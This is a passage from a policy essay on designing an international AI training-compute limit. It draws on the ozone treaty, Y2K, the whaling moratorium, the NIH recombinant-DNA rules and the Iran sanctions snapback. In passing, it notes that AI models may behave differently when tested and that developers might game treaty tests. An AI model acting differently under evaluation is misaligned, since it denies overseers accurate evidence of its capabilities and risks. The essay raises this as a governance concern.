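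The procedure is slow, though. The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and it took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' depositary notice, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996). Those eight months came on top of the six-month notice required before the meeting. The delay was acceptable for CFCs because nobody was finding ways to make each tonne do far more damage. An AI treaty could use adjustments for regular cuts in the training limit, but it would still need a power to act faster in emergencies.

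Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty with the same rules could lower its training limit by adjustment. But if developers switched to methods that need little training, such as letting finished models compute for longer, governments might have to ratify a new set of controls.

### The world without the treaty

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody had regulated CFCs and similar chemicals. Their computer model linked atmospheric chemistry to temperature and winds, so ozone loss could change the weather patterns that in turn affect ozone. They assumed production of the chemicals would grow by 3% a year.

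In the simulation, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The polar losses, which are seasonal in the real Antarctic, lasted all year. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes, which include most of Europe and the United States.

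These results would be easy to dismiss if they came from an untested theory. But by 2009, scientists had measured the process that destroys the ozone. Over Antarctica, it works like this:

1. In the cold of the polar winter, clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on their particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into active ones.
2. When sunlight returns, chlorine atoms attack ozone and form chlorine monoxide.
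3. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide join, and sunlight breaks up the pair and frees the chlorine atoms again.

Each round of the cycle turns two ozone molecules into three ordinary oxygen molecules (2O₃ → 3O₂) and leaves the chlorine free to react again. In 1988, scientists attributed about 80% of the Antarctic ozone loss to this cycle.

The simulation applies a process that scientists can already observe to a world with more chlorine. Even its most surprising result, the tropical collapse, comes from the kind of reaction that causes the Antarctic hole. A sceptic can check the reaction rates in a laboratory, or run another model with different rates, without having to trust the people who raised the alarm. Scientists can therefore call the Montreal Protocol a success although nobody has seen the disaster it prevented.

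The growth assumption is weaker than the chemistry. At 3% a year, production in 2065 would be ten times its 1987 level, and governments would have to do nothing about it even as people were getting sunburned. They would surely have acted at some point, and some already had, since the Protocol's preamble mentions earlier national and regional controls on CFCs. The simulation therefore shows the harm of never regulating, which is greater than the harm this treaty prevented. To estimate the harm from a missed trigger in 1987, one would have to compare the real treaty with one signed five or ten years later.

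Good evidence has not convinced everyone. The University of Sheffield's *Debunking the Myth of Environmental "Hoaxes"* describes online comments that call climate change the latest in a long line of hoaxes and exaggerations, and answers them with the examples of acid rain and the ozone layer. Many people who don't know about chlorine monoxide remember that a frightening problem disappeared from the news.

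### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers stored years as two digits because memory was expensive. As 2000 approached, experts feared that computers would read "00" as 1900 and that banks, power stations and air traffic control would all fail at once. Governments and companies searched millions of lines of code and replaced equipment that might contain the fault.

*If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, in The Conversation, puts the worldwide cost of Y2K preparations at around $300 billion. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, in Slate, gives a range of $200 billion to $500 billion, including $100 billion in the United States.

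Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. According to The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*, a video shop charged a New York customer a late fee of $91,000, some Australian bus ticket machines printed the wrong date, and a US spy satellite was out of action for a few days. There would have been few failures if the repairs had worked, but also if most of them had been unnecessary.

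But not everyone had made the repairs, so sceptics could compare outcomes with and without them. The most detailed sceptical case in an academic journal is *The Y2K scare* (2005), by the economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the danger in print in 1999. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. Yet these countries had no more trouble than Britain or Australia. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing also reopened with few problems.

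Quiggin's second argument is that the seriousness of the problem could have been judged before 2000. Many organisations had started their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their computers already had to handle the new date. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would happen in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, the best forecast was that there would be none in 2000 either. Quiggin would have repaired beforehand the few systems that could not be allowed to stop, and fixed the rest only if they failed.

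Defenders of the spending had several replies:

- **Less dependence on computers:** Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, told Barton of the New Zealand Herald that countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam relied on technology much less. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy.
- **Hidden work:** According to The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000), large companies in Italy and Spain had not ignored the bug, even though their governments said less about it.
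- **Borrowed solutions:** The CFO also argues that the US and UK paid more because they went first, and then helped others. Quiggin answers that this does not fit the claim that somebody had to check every device, and asks why Australia did not borrow solutions too.
- **Unreported failures:** A US presidential council said that firms rarely report faults they fix quickly. In surveys before the New Year, over 70% of companies had already had a glitch, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Quiggin takes this as proof that fixing faults as they appeared worked well.

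The replies about hidden work and borrowed solutions are partly right. A software company that corrects a widely used program protects customers in Rome as well as in Sydney, so the fact that Italy had few problems at New Year does not prove that all the American spending was wasted. But shared corrections cannot explain why millions of unchecked devices kept working. The bug was real, and repairing critical systems was probably sensible, but the belief that almost every machine needed checking was a false alarm.

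It is uncertain how much money was wasted because of that belief. The research company IDC blamed exaggeration for $70 billion of the worldwide cost, less than a quarter of a $300 billion total, while Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted. A proper evaluation might have narrowed the disagreement, but Australia's programme, which cost an estimated A$12 billion, produced a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits.

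### Why voters do not reward prevention

Prevention can hurt a government politically even when it works. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. Doubling relief payments before an election raised the party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point on average. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

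In the worked example, cutting the training limit after an alarm averts an expected loss of 7.75 units for each unit it costs. That is about half the return on disaster preparedness, which voters already ignore. A minister who supported the cut would have to defend idle data centres at the next election without being able to point to anyone it had saved.

The $15 estimate applies to money the US actually spent on preparing for floods, storms and similar events, which recur often enough for researchers to compare places that prepared with places that did not. It doesn't mean that all precautions are good value, as the year 2000 bug shows. Some governments took that bug seriously. Managers and officials who left a computer unrepaired risked personal blame and lawsuits if it failed, especially in English-speaking countries, but nobody sued them for spending too much. Political incentives can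 therefore produce too little prevention or too much, depending on who would get the blame.

### Telling a successful cut from a needless one

A treaty body that acts cannot observe what would have happened if it had done nothing, but it can collect evidence that remains useful after it acts. It could start by publishing predictions beforehand. Three weeks before 1 January 2000, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson published an assessment of his university's systems, subtitled "Reasons not to panic" (Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*). His assessment is stronger evidence than the explanations that came afterwards, because he could not have fitted it to the outcome. Anderson also complained that few experts would predict anything and that many organisations kept their findings secret.

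Before a cut, a technical body could state what it expects to see if the danger is real, such as how well small models trained with a new method will perform or what a developer outside the treaty will soon achieve. But a detailed prediction about AI may reveal the method itself, and some predictions become unreliable once they are public because developers can tune their models to a test. The body could instead give sealed predictions to member governments and publish a digital fingerprint of the file to prove later that nobody had changed it.

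Alarms would be too rare, and too often false, for anyone to judge the body by them alone. The body should therefore also forecast things it can check more often, such as how much training efficiency will improve in the next three months.

Supervised tests below the limit could provide some of that evidence. The MIRI draft already allows such tests, since it permits runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if inspectors approve. If the experts suspect that a new method cuts the necessary computation tenfold, they can train one small model with the old method and another with the new, then compare them. This would show fairly directly whether it does.

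It is harder to tell whether a large model built the same way would be dangerous. Some methods help more at larger scale, so a small test could make a real danger look like a false alarm. Training the large model would settle the question, but the treaty forbids it. Ozone researchers did not have this problem, because they could study chlorine in a laboratory without harming the atmosphere. Unlike chlorine, an AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested.

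Independent reviewers would help most if governments appointed them before anyone knew the outcome. The agencies that ran the year 2000 programmes also reported on them afterwards and declared them more successful than expected. Quiggin recommends evaluating programmes after the event and appointing official sceptics. The Catholic Church long had such a sceptic, the "devil's advocate", who collected evidence against proposed saints. Pope John Paul II abolished the post in 1983 and then created more saints than all his predecessors since the 16th century combined. But Quiggin doubts that official sceptics would have stopped the overspending on the bug.

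The ozone research included people with an interest in finding that CFCs were harmless. The Chemical Manufacturers Association helped pay for the 1987 flights and co-sponsored the meeting that settled the debate. A scientist from Du Pont, which produced CFCs, took part in that meeting. Industry's involvement made the result harder for it to reject. AI companies could also join a review, but they would know far more about their models than the other reviewers and might be the only ones able to run the tests. Each government might also keep the other country's reviewers away from its most advanced systems. A panel that could not see the evidence would have to rely on the company or government it was supposed to check.

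Without such checks, experts who were wrong can also invoke the prevention paradox. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US response to the year 2000 bug, said in January 2000 that the world as we knew it would have ended if people had stopped work two years earlier. No one could refute this by pointing to the quiet New Year. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, another disputed alarm, leaves the same doubt about whether the precaution was needed.

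A government that wanted to keep a needless cut to a treaty limit because it hurt a rival could claim that the cut had prevented a catastrophe, and this would be hard to disprove. To make this harder to do, the technical body should state on the day of the cut which test results would lead it to recommend raising the limit again, and set a deadline for the reviewers to report those results.

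## Undoing a measure: whaling, gene-splicing rules and the Iran sanctions

A precaution can stay in force even when its makers promised to review it. In 1982, the member states of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) set all commercial catch limits to zero and promised a review by 1990, but the limits are still zero. US health officials restricted gene-splicing experiments in 1976 and began loosening the rules two and a half years later. The UN Security Council agreed in 2015 to lift its sanctions on Iran, but on terms that let a single government bring them back, and in 2025 three European governments did. Much of the difference between these outcomes came from the rules on who had to act for a restriction to continue, how many had to agree, and what they had to prove.

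### A pause with no end date

The whaling decision added a paragraph to the Schedule, the binding rules attached to the whaling convention of 1946. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set commercial catch limits at zero for the 1985/86 and 1986 seasons "and thereafter". Members were to follow the best scientific advice, assess the effects of the ban by 1990 at the latest, and consider other limits. But the text had no provision for a failure to agree on other limits, so the zero limits continued.

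The convention, reproduced in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946), requires three quarters of the votes cast for any such change. In 1982, the moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. That was 78%, so it would have failed if two supporters had voted no. The same rule has protected the ban since then, because just over a quarter of the voters can keep it in place. In 2006, pro-whaling states won a vote by 33 to 32 on a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. They would have needed 49 of those 65 votes to change a catch limit.

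The voting rule also blocks stricter protection. IISD reports that in 2018 a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic received 39 votes to 25, or 61%, and failed. It failed again at the 2026 meeting in Hobart, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Walschutzgebiet im Südatlantik scheitert erneut an Blockade* (2026). Requiring a high majority therefore protects whatever rule is in force, which made the moratorium hard to adopt and later hard to lift.

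### Why an approved formula did not end the moratorium

Members had two reasons for the pause, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners’ meeting* (2002): scientists lacked the information to set safe catches with the method then in use, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Research could supply the missing information but not settle the disagreement.

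The IWC's Scientific Committee spent more than eight years on a better method for setting quotas, the Revised Management Procedure. Hammond and Donovan (2024), in *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission*, say it explicitly takes scientific uncertainty into account. It would allow no catch from a population below 54% of its pre-hunting size and set quotas that let populations climb above 70% of that size. The committee tested it in computer simulations and backed it unanimously.

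At the 1993 meeting in Kyoto, the Commission declined to adopt the procedure. Philip Hammond resigned as the committee's chair in protest. In The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, he said the reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political". He also stressed that adopting the procedure would not have committed anyone to ending the moratorium. The Commission did adopt it in 1994, but has never used it to set a commercial catch.

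By then members had agreed on a further condition. They wanted an inspection scheme to make sure that whalers kept to their quotas, which was reasonable, since illegal and unreported whaling had been rampant. But a working group that began in 1994 was still stuck in 2001 on these questions:

- how many international observers to send
- how to track whaling ships
- how quickly crews must report their catch
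- whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed
- how to trace whale products on the market
- who should pay

In October 2002, 37 of the 49 members met and set up three more working groups. The talks broke down in 2006.

### Bad faith or good conservation?

Whaling countries believe the conditions for lifting the moratorium have kept changing. The Independent reported in 1993 that the anti-whaling majority, led by countries such as the US, Britain and Australia, aimed to extend the moratorium indefinitely, however healthy the whale stocks. Firstpost notes that Japan has long argued the moratorium was meant to be temporary.

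Defenders of the ban answered Hammond at once. *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a letter to The Independent, asked whether a minority of nations intent on whaling should dominate the Commission instead. It added that nobody outside the committee had yet established that its simulations were right. That last point is fair for any technical body, since experts who agree can share a mistake. But the committee had about a hundred members from countries on both sides, and the Commission's later adoption of the procedure weakens the objection.

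The conservation case rests more on results. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), a campaign group, credits the moratorium with preventing the extinction of several great whale species and letting some populations recover. It argues that whales can now withstand less hunting because they face growing threats from climate change, pollution and fishing gear. By its count, Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, or roughly 1,150 a year. The Maritime Executive cites an estimate of 2.9 million killed over the whole 20th century, or 29,000 a year.

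This is strong evidence for the original ban and for keeping it on depleted species. It is weaker evidence for keeping the ban on Antarctic minke whales, which scientists in the early 1990s estimated at about 750,000, enough to sustain modest catches. Many people would still oppose killing them however many there were, a legitimate view that some governments held in 1982. However, those governments voted for a text that promised a review based on science, so the charge of bad faith is partly justified. The original alarm was correct, but the ban stayed in place after some stocks were no longer in danger.

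### How the whaling countries got out

Norway objected to the moratorium in 1982, so it was never bound by it. In 1993 it allowed its whalers to take 296 minke whales, 160 for commerce and the rest for research. Iceland did not object at the time. It left the IWC in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a late objection, and resumed whaling in 2006, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Japan later withdrew its original objection and then hunted under the convention's exemption for scientific research.

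In 2018, Japan proposed several changes, including one that would let a simple majority alter quotas instead of a three-quarters majority. The Animal Welfare Institute's *IWC67 in Florianopolis, Brazil* (2018) lists this change among measures that would restart commercial whaling. The other members refused, and Japan left the IWC and resumed commercial whaling in 2019. The three-quarters rule kept the ban in place but drove out a country the ban was meant to restrain.

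The remaining members are still arguing over commercial whaling. Kessler (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that a draft resolution from Antigua and Barbuda, Palau and others to make it possible again was dropped on the last day of the Hobart meeting.

Whales could survive these departures because three countries kill far fewer of them than the old industry did. A training limit would be more fragile. If one major AI power left because it could not get a needless cut in the limit reversed, its developers could build the dangerous model that everyone else had agreed not to build.

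### Loosening the rules on gene-splicing

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the scientists' recommendations into detailed guidelines. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, released them on 23 June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that Fredrickson did not wait for the environmental impact statement because allowing the research to proceed seemed most urgent.

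The guidelines set physical and biological containment requirements for each type of experiment, with stricter requirements for those that seemed riskier. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary laboratory practice to the sealed rooms used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines also ruled out a few things for the time being, such as deliberately releasing altered organisms.

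This scale made later changes easier to agree on. Officials could move one type of experiment down a level, see what happened, and leave the others where they were, without having to decide whether gene-splicing as a whole was safe. The whaling moratorium, by contrast, set every commercial catch limit at zero, so any exception reopened the argument about the whole ban.

At first, though, the guidelines included no procedure for revising them. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reports that by 1978 they had proved unnecessarily restrictive and needed such a procedure written into them. Without one, a proposal to change the rules could look like an attempt to break them. An activist health secretary and members of Congress who wanted a new regulatory agency may also have slowed the first revision.

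New gene-splicing rules took effect on 2 January 1979, and NIH then revised them about every three months. A standing committee of scientists and lay members reviewed proposed changes in public, and the NIH director decided whether to approve them. To approve a major change, the director had to find that it presented no significant risk to health or the environment. Changes did not need a legislative vote, and no single critic could block them.

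The procedure was this simple partly because the guidelines were not a law. Federal agencies enforced them as a condition of funding, and most companies complied voluntarily. Congress considered extending the rules to private industry but never passed a law to do so. If it had, each relaxation might have required a new act, or at least a much slower procedure.

By the early 1980s, NIH had relaxed its rules for most gene-splicing experiments, and other industrial countries had done much the same. The precautions probably delayed the research by no more than two or three years, which was a tolerable loss even if the suspected danger was not real.

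### Did NIH relax the rules too quickly?

Some critics thought the gene-splicing rules were relaxed too soon. Much of the safety evidence concerned one weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. In a closely watched experiment, NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into such bacteria and gave them to mice, which hardly ever became infected. Critics replied that this proved little about other bacteria, other viruses or the health of laboratory workers. The historian Susan Wright later argued that scientists had narrowed the debate to whether the weakened strain could start an epidemic, and that researchers and companies that wanted to get on with the work had too much influence over the answer.

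These objections were reasonable given what people knew in 1979. The scientists who understood the risks also stood to gain from looser rules, as AI developers would. But researchers have since run a vast number of experiments under the relaxed rules without causing a known epidemic, which is good evidence that most of the early restrictions were unnecessary. That doesn't mean scientists could have known this in 1976, or that the restrictions NIH kept were useless.

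Relaxing a restriction in steps also partly avoids the prevention paradox, because if conditions stay safe after officials lift one part, that is evidence the part was unnecessary. The method works only if officials would notice a mistake at one step and the mistake would be small enough to correct. Raising a training limit slightly might not meet that condition, because states could not recall a dangerous model once it had spread.

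### How the Iran snapback reversed the veto

Between 2006 and 2010, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. In 2015, Iran agreed to limit the programme in return for relief. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but under normal rules Russia or China could have vetoed that. The drafters therefore made the Council vote on keeping the relief, not on ending it. Resolution 2231, whose text is in the United Nations' *7488th Meeting (AM)*, lays down the procedure:

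1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another.
2. If no Council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. The Council votes on the resolution within thirty days of the notification.
4. If it adopts no such resolution, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again after the thirtieth day.

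This procedure became known as the snapback. Because any permanent member could veto the resolution in step 3, the United States, Britain and France could each restore the sanctions alone.

The standard of evidence was very low. Britain's UN ambassador, Barbara Woodward, told the Council that a participant only had to report an issue that it believed was a serious breach (quoted in Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). No inspector had to confirm the breach. The resolution did offer some protection against mistakes. The complaining state could stop the process within the thirty days by reporting that the parties had resolved the issue, and the sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that had complied with the deal.

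The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after President Trump had left the deal. It argued in a letter to the Council that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not affect a right that the resolution gave the United States by name (United Nations, 2020). Thirteen of the fifteen members wrote to oppose the move, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast*. Indonesia, which held the Council presidency, said it could take no further action without consensus. *Nations Rebuff U.S. on Iran* (Davenport, 2020) adds that the rejection may have persuaded Iran not to retaliate.

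On the American reading, the sanctions should have returned because the Council did nothing, but other states carried on as before. Even with a binding trigger, governments have to agree on who may use it.

### A deadline that hastened the decision

The resolution was due to end on 18 October 2025, and the power to restore sanctions, known as the snapback, would end with it. France, Germany and Britain had known about Iran's breaches since 2019. They opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020, then suspended it. For more than five years after that, they held off using the snapback.

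On 8 August 2025, their foreign ministers wrote to the UN that they could not let the Council's decisions lapse without a reliable agreement to replace them. The letter, in the UK government's *Iran nuclear* (2025), gave Iran until the end of the month. On 28 August they triggered the snapback, a thirty-day process they could have started as late as about 17 September. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains that they wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October.

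The Europeans also had reasons to act besides the deadline. That June, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors. Several hundred kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, were unaccounted for. Any of this might have led the Europeans to act even without a deadline.

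But they had also offered to postpone the deadline. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025), they would have extended both the resolution and the snapback if Iran had resumed talks, met its inspection duties and addressed concerns about the enriched uranium. So they were willing to wait as long as they could still act later. By 10 September, Iran and the inspectors had agreed on how to resume cooperation. The agreement contained no firm dates, and the Europeans could not have checked within the thirty days whether Iran was keeping to it (Security Council Report), though they could have with another six months.

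The same pressure would arise under an AI treaty. In an earlier example, the chance of danger after an alarm was 15.5%, and cutting the limit meant scrapping data centres at a loss of 3. States did best to wait a month for a study unless the danger was fairly likely to strike first. But if their power to cut the limit expires before the study is finished, states that wait can never act, and their expected loss is 7.75. They should therefore scrap the data centres at once, although the alarm is probably false.

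An expiry date on a power thus has almost the opposite effect to one on a measure. When a thirty-day emergency limit under the MIRI draft lapses, the technical body can impose another, so it has less reason to hurry. In the Iran case, using the power also cancelled the expiry, because Resolution 2231's ten-year end date would not apply once the sanctions had returned. A clause meant to close the matter in 2025 therefore led to sanctions with no end date.

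### Sanctions without inspectors

On 19 September, the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions relief. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September. If restoring them had required a new resolution, Western governments might have found the nine votes needed to pass it, but Russia and China could have vetoed it.

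Russia and China called the snapback process null and void. The Russian Mission to the UN argued that a party that breaks an agreement loses the right to use the agreement's remedies, and that the Europeans had broken this one by keeping some of their own sanctions. The complaint had some substance, since the United States had left the deal first and Iran had lost much of the economic benefit it was promised. But the text of the resolution doesn't bar a participant accused of a breach from triggering snapback, and most Council members considered it valid.

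The dispute has since made the sanctions hard to enforce. They came back automatically, but the expert panel that was supposed to monitor them did not, because its members needed approval and the Council's sanctions committee works by consensus. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that Russia and China rejected the candidates in April 2026 and opposed updates to the sanctions list. The dispute also delayed the Council's monthly programme and the appointment of chairs for its other committees.

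The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes that the panel's mandate, unlike the committee's, had a fixed term. On 17 September 2026, eleven members voted to extend the mandate for a year, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. The panel had never begun work. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep* (2026) reports that France was considering an outside monitoring team, like the one several countries formed after Russia ended UN monitoring of the North Korea sanctions in 2024.

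The war that began with American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 makes it impossible to isolate the effects of the sanctions. But the voting record is enough to show a flaw in the design, which protected the sanctions, but not the monitoring, from a veto. An AI treaty could make the same mistake if a lower training limit stayed in force automatically but inspectors needed a new mandate every year.

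### Why states sign agreements that end

Despite these troubles, end dates are common. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of international agreements and found that the typical one has a finite duration. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2020) reports finite durations for just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80% of economic ones.

An end date protects governments from being stuck with a bad bargain. They cannot foresee how an agreement will affect them in ten years, and may refuse to sign without that protection. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found that governments use end dates more when uncertainty is high and when they are more averse to risk, and less when end dates are burdensome. According to Koremenos (2019), an end date can even make a promise more believable. One plausible reason is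 that a government has less to gain from breaking an agreement it can soon renegotiate.

The departures of Iceland and Japan from the IWC fit this argument, since neither could expect the moratorium to end. AI treaties would also involve much uncertainty, which favours a limited term. But the data show what governments choose, and a popular choice may still be a bad one for a particular danger. Companies pay higher tariffs when a trade agreement lapses, but only until diplomats agree on a new one, whereas a developer may use a gap of a few months in a training limit to train a model that no later agreement can recall.

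### Defaults, majorities and proof

Two governments that review a restriction every year can either let it lapse unless both vote to renew it, or keep it unless both vote to repeal it. Suppose each government has a 90% chance of voting to keep a restriction that is needed and a 30% chance of voting to keep one that is not needed, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Needed restriction survives one vote | Needless restriction survives one vote | Needed restriction survives five votes |
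|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses unless both renew it | 81% | 9% | 35% |
| Stays unless both repeal it | 99% | 51% | 95% |

Letting the restriction lapse by default removes false alarms quickly, but repeated votes are dangerous when states need the restriction for many years. Using the losses from the worked example (1 for a year of restraint, 50 for a disaster) and a 15.5% chance of danger, the average loss from one vote is about 1.7 if the restriction lapses by default and about 0.7 if it stays. If the chance of danger is below about 4.5%, lapsing by default gives the smaller average loss.

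In this model, even the second rule would remove a needless restriction within two years on average. The whaling ban has lasted forty years, partly because more than two governments vote on it and partly because the same governments vote the same way each time. Mistakes even out over repeated votes, but a state that benefits from its rival's restraint will vote to keep the restriction every year, whatever the evidence.

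Each design choice reduces one error and makes the other more likely:

| Choice | Guards against | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| The measure lapses unless states renew it | A false alarm that lasts | A missed trigger if one state blocks renewal |
| The measure stays unless states repeal it | A missed trigger through delay or a veto | A false alarm that lasts, and members that leave |
| A high majority to tighten | False alarms | Missed triggers |
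| A high majority to loosen | A missed trigger through hasty repeal | A false alarm that lasts |
| One state can restore the limit | Missed triggers | False alarms, and refusal by others to comply |
| Officials loosen in steps on expert advice | A false alarm that lasts | A missed trigger if the experts are biased |
| The power to tighten expires | False alarms after that date | False alarms just before it and missed triggers after it |

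Drafters can combine these, for example by letting a small group tighten the limit for a short time and requiring broad agreement to keep the tighter limit longer. Or they could leave renewal to one official, as the WHO does with its three-month recommendations. A single decision-maker can also undo a mistake quickly, as the US Commerce Secretary did with the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, though the company had to make promises in return.

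The required proof matters as much as the vote. The snapback required only a participant's belief, which made it quick to use and easy to dispute. NIH's director had to find no significant risk, but could do so one experiment at a time. The IWC promised to follow the best scientific advice but did not specify what result would reopen whaling, so members could accept the scientists' formula and then add a condition about inspection. An AI treaty could prevent this by naming the test results that would restore the old limit unless states voted otherwise. But this would give developers a reason to game those tests, and a state that had found a new danger would have to win a vote to stop the limit from going up.
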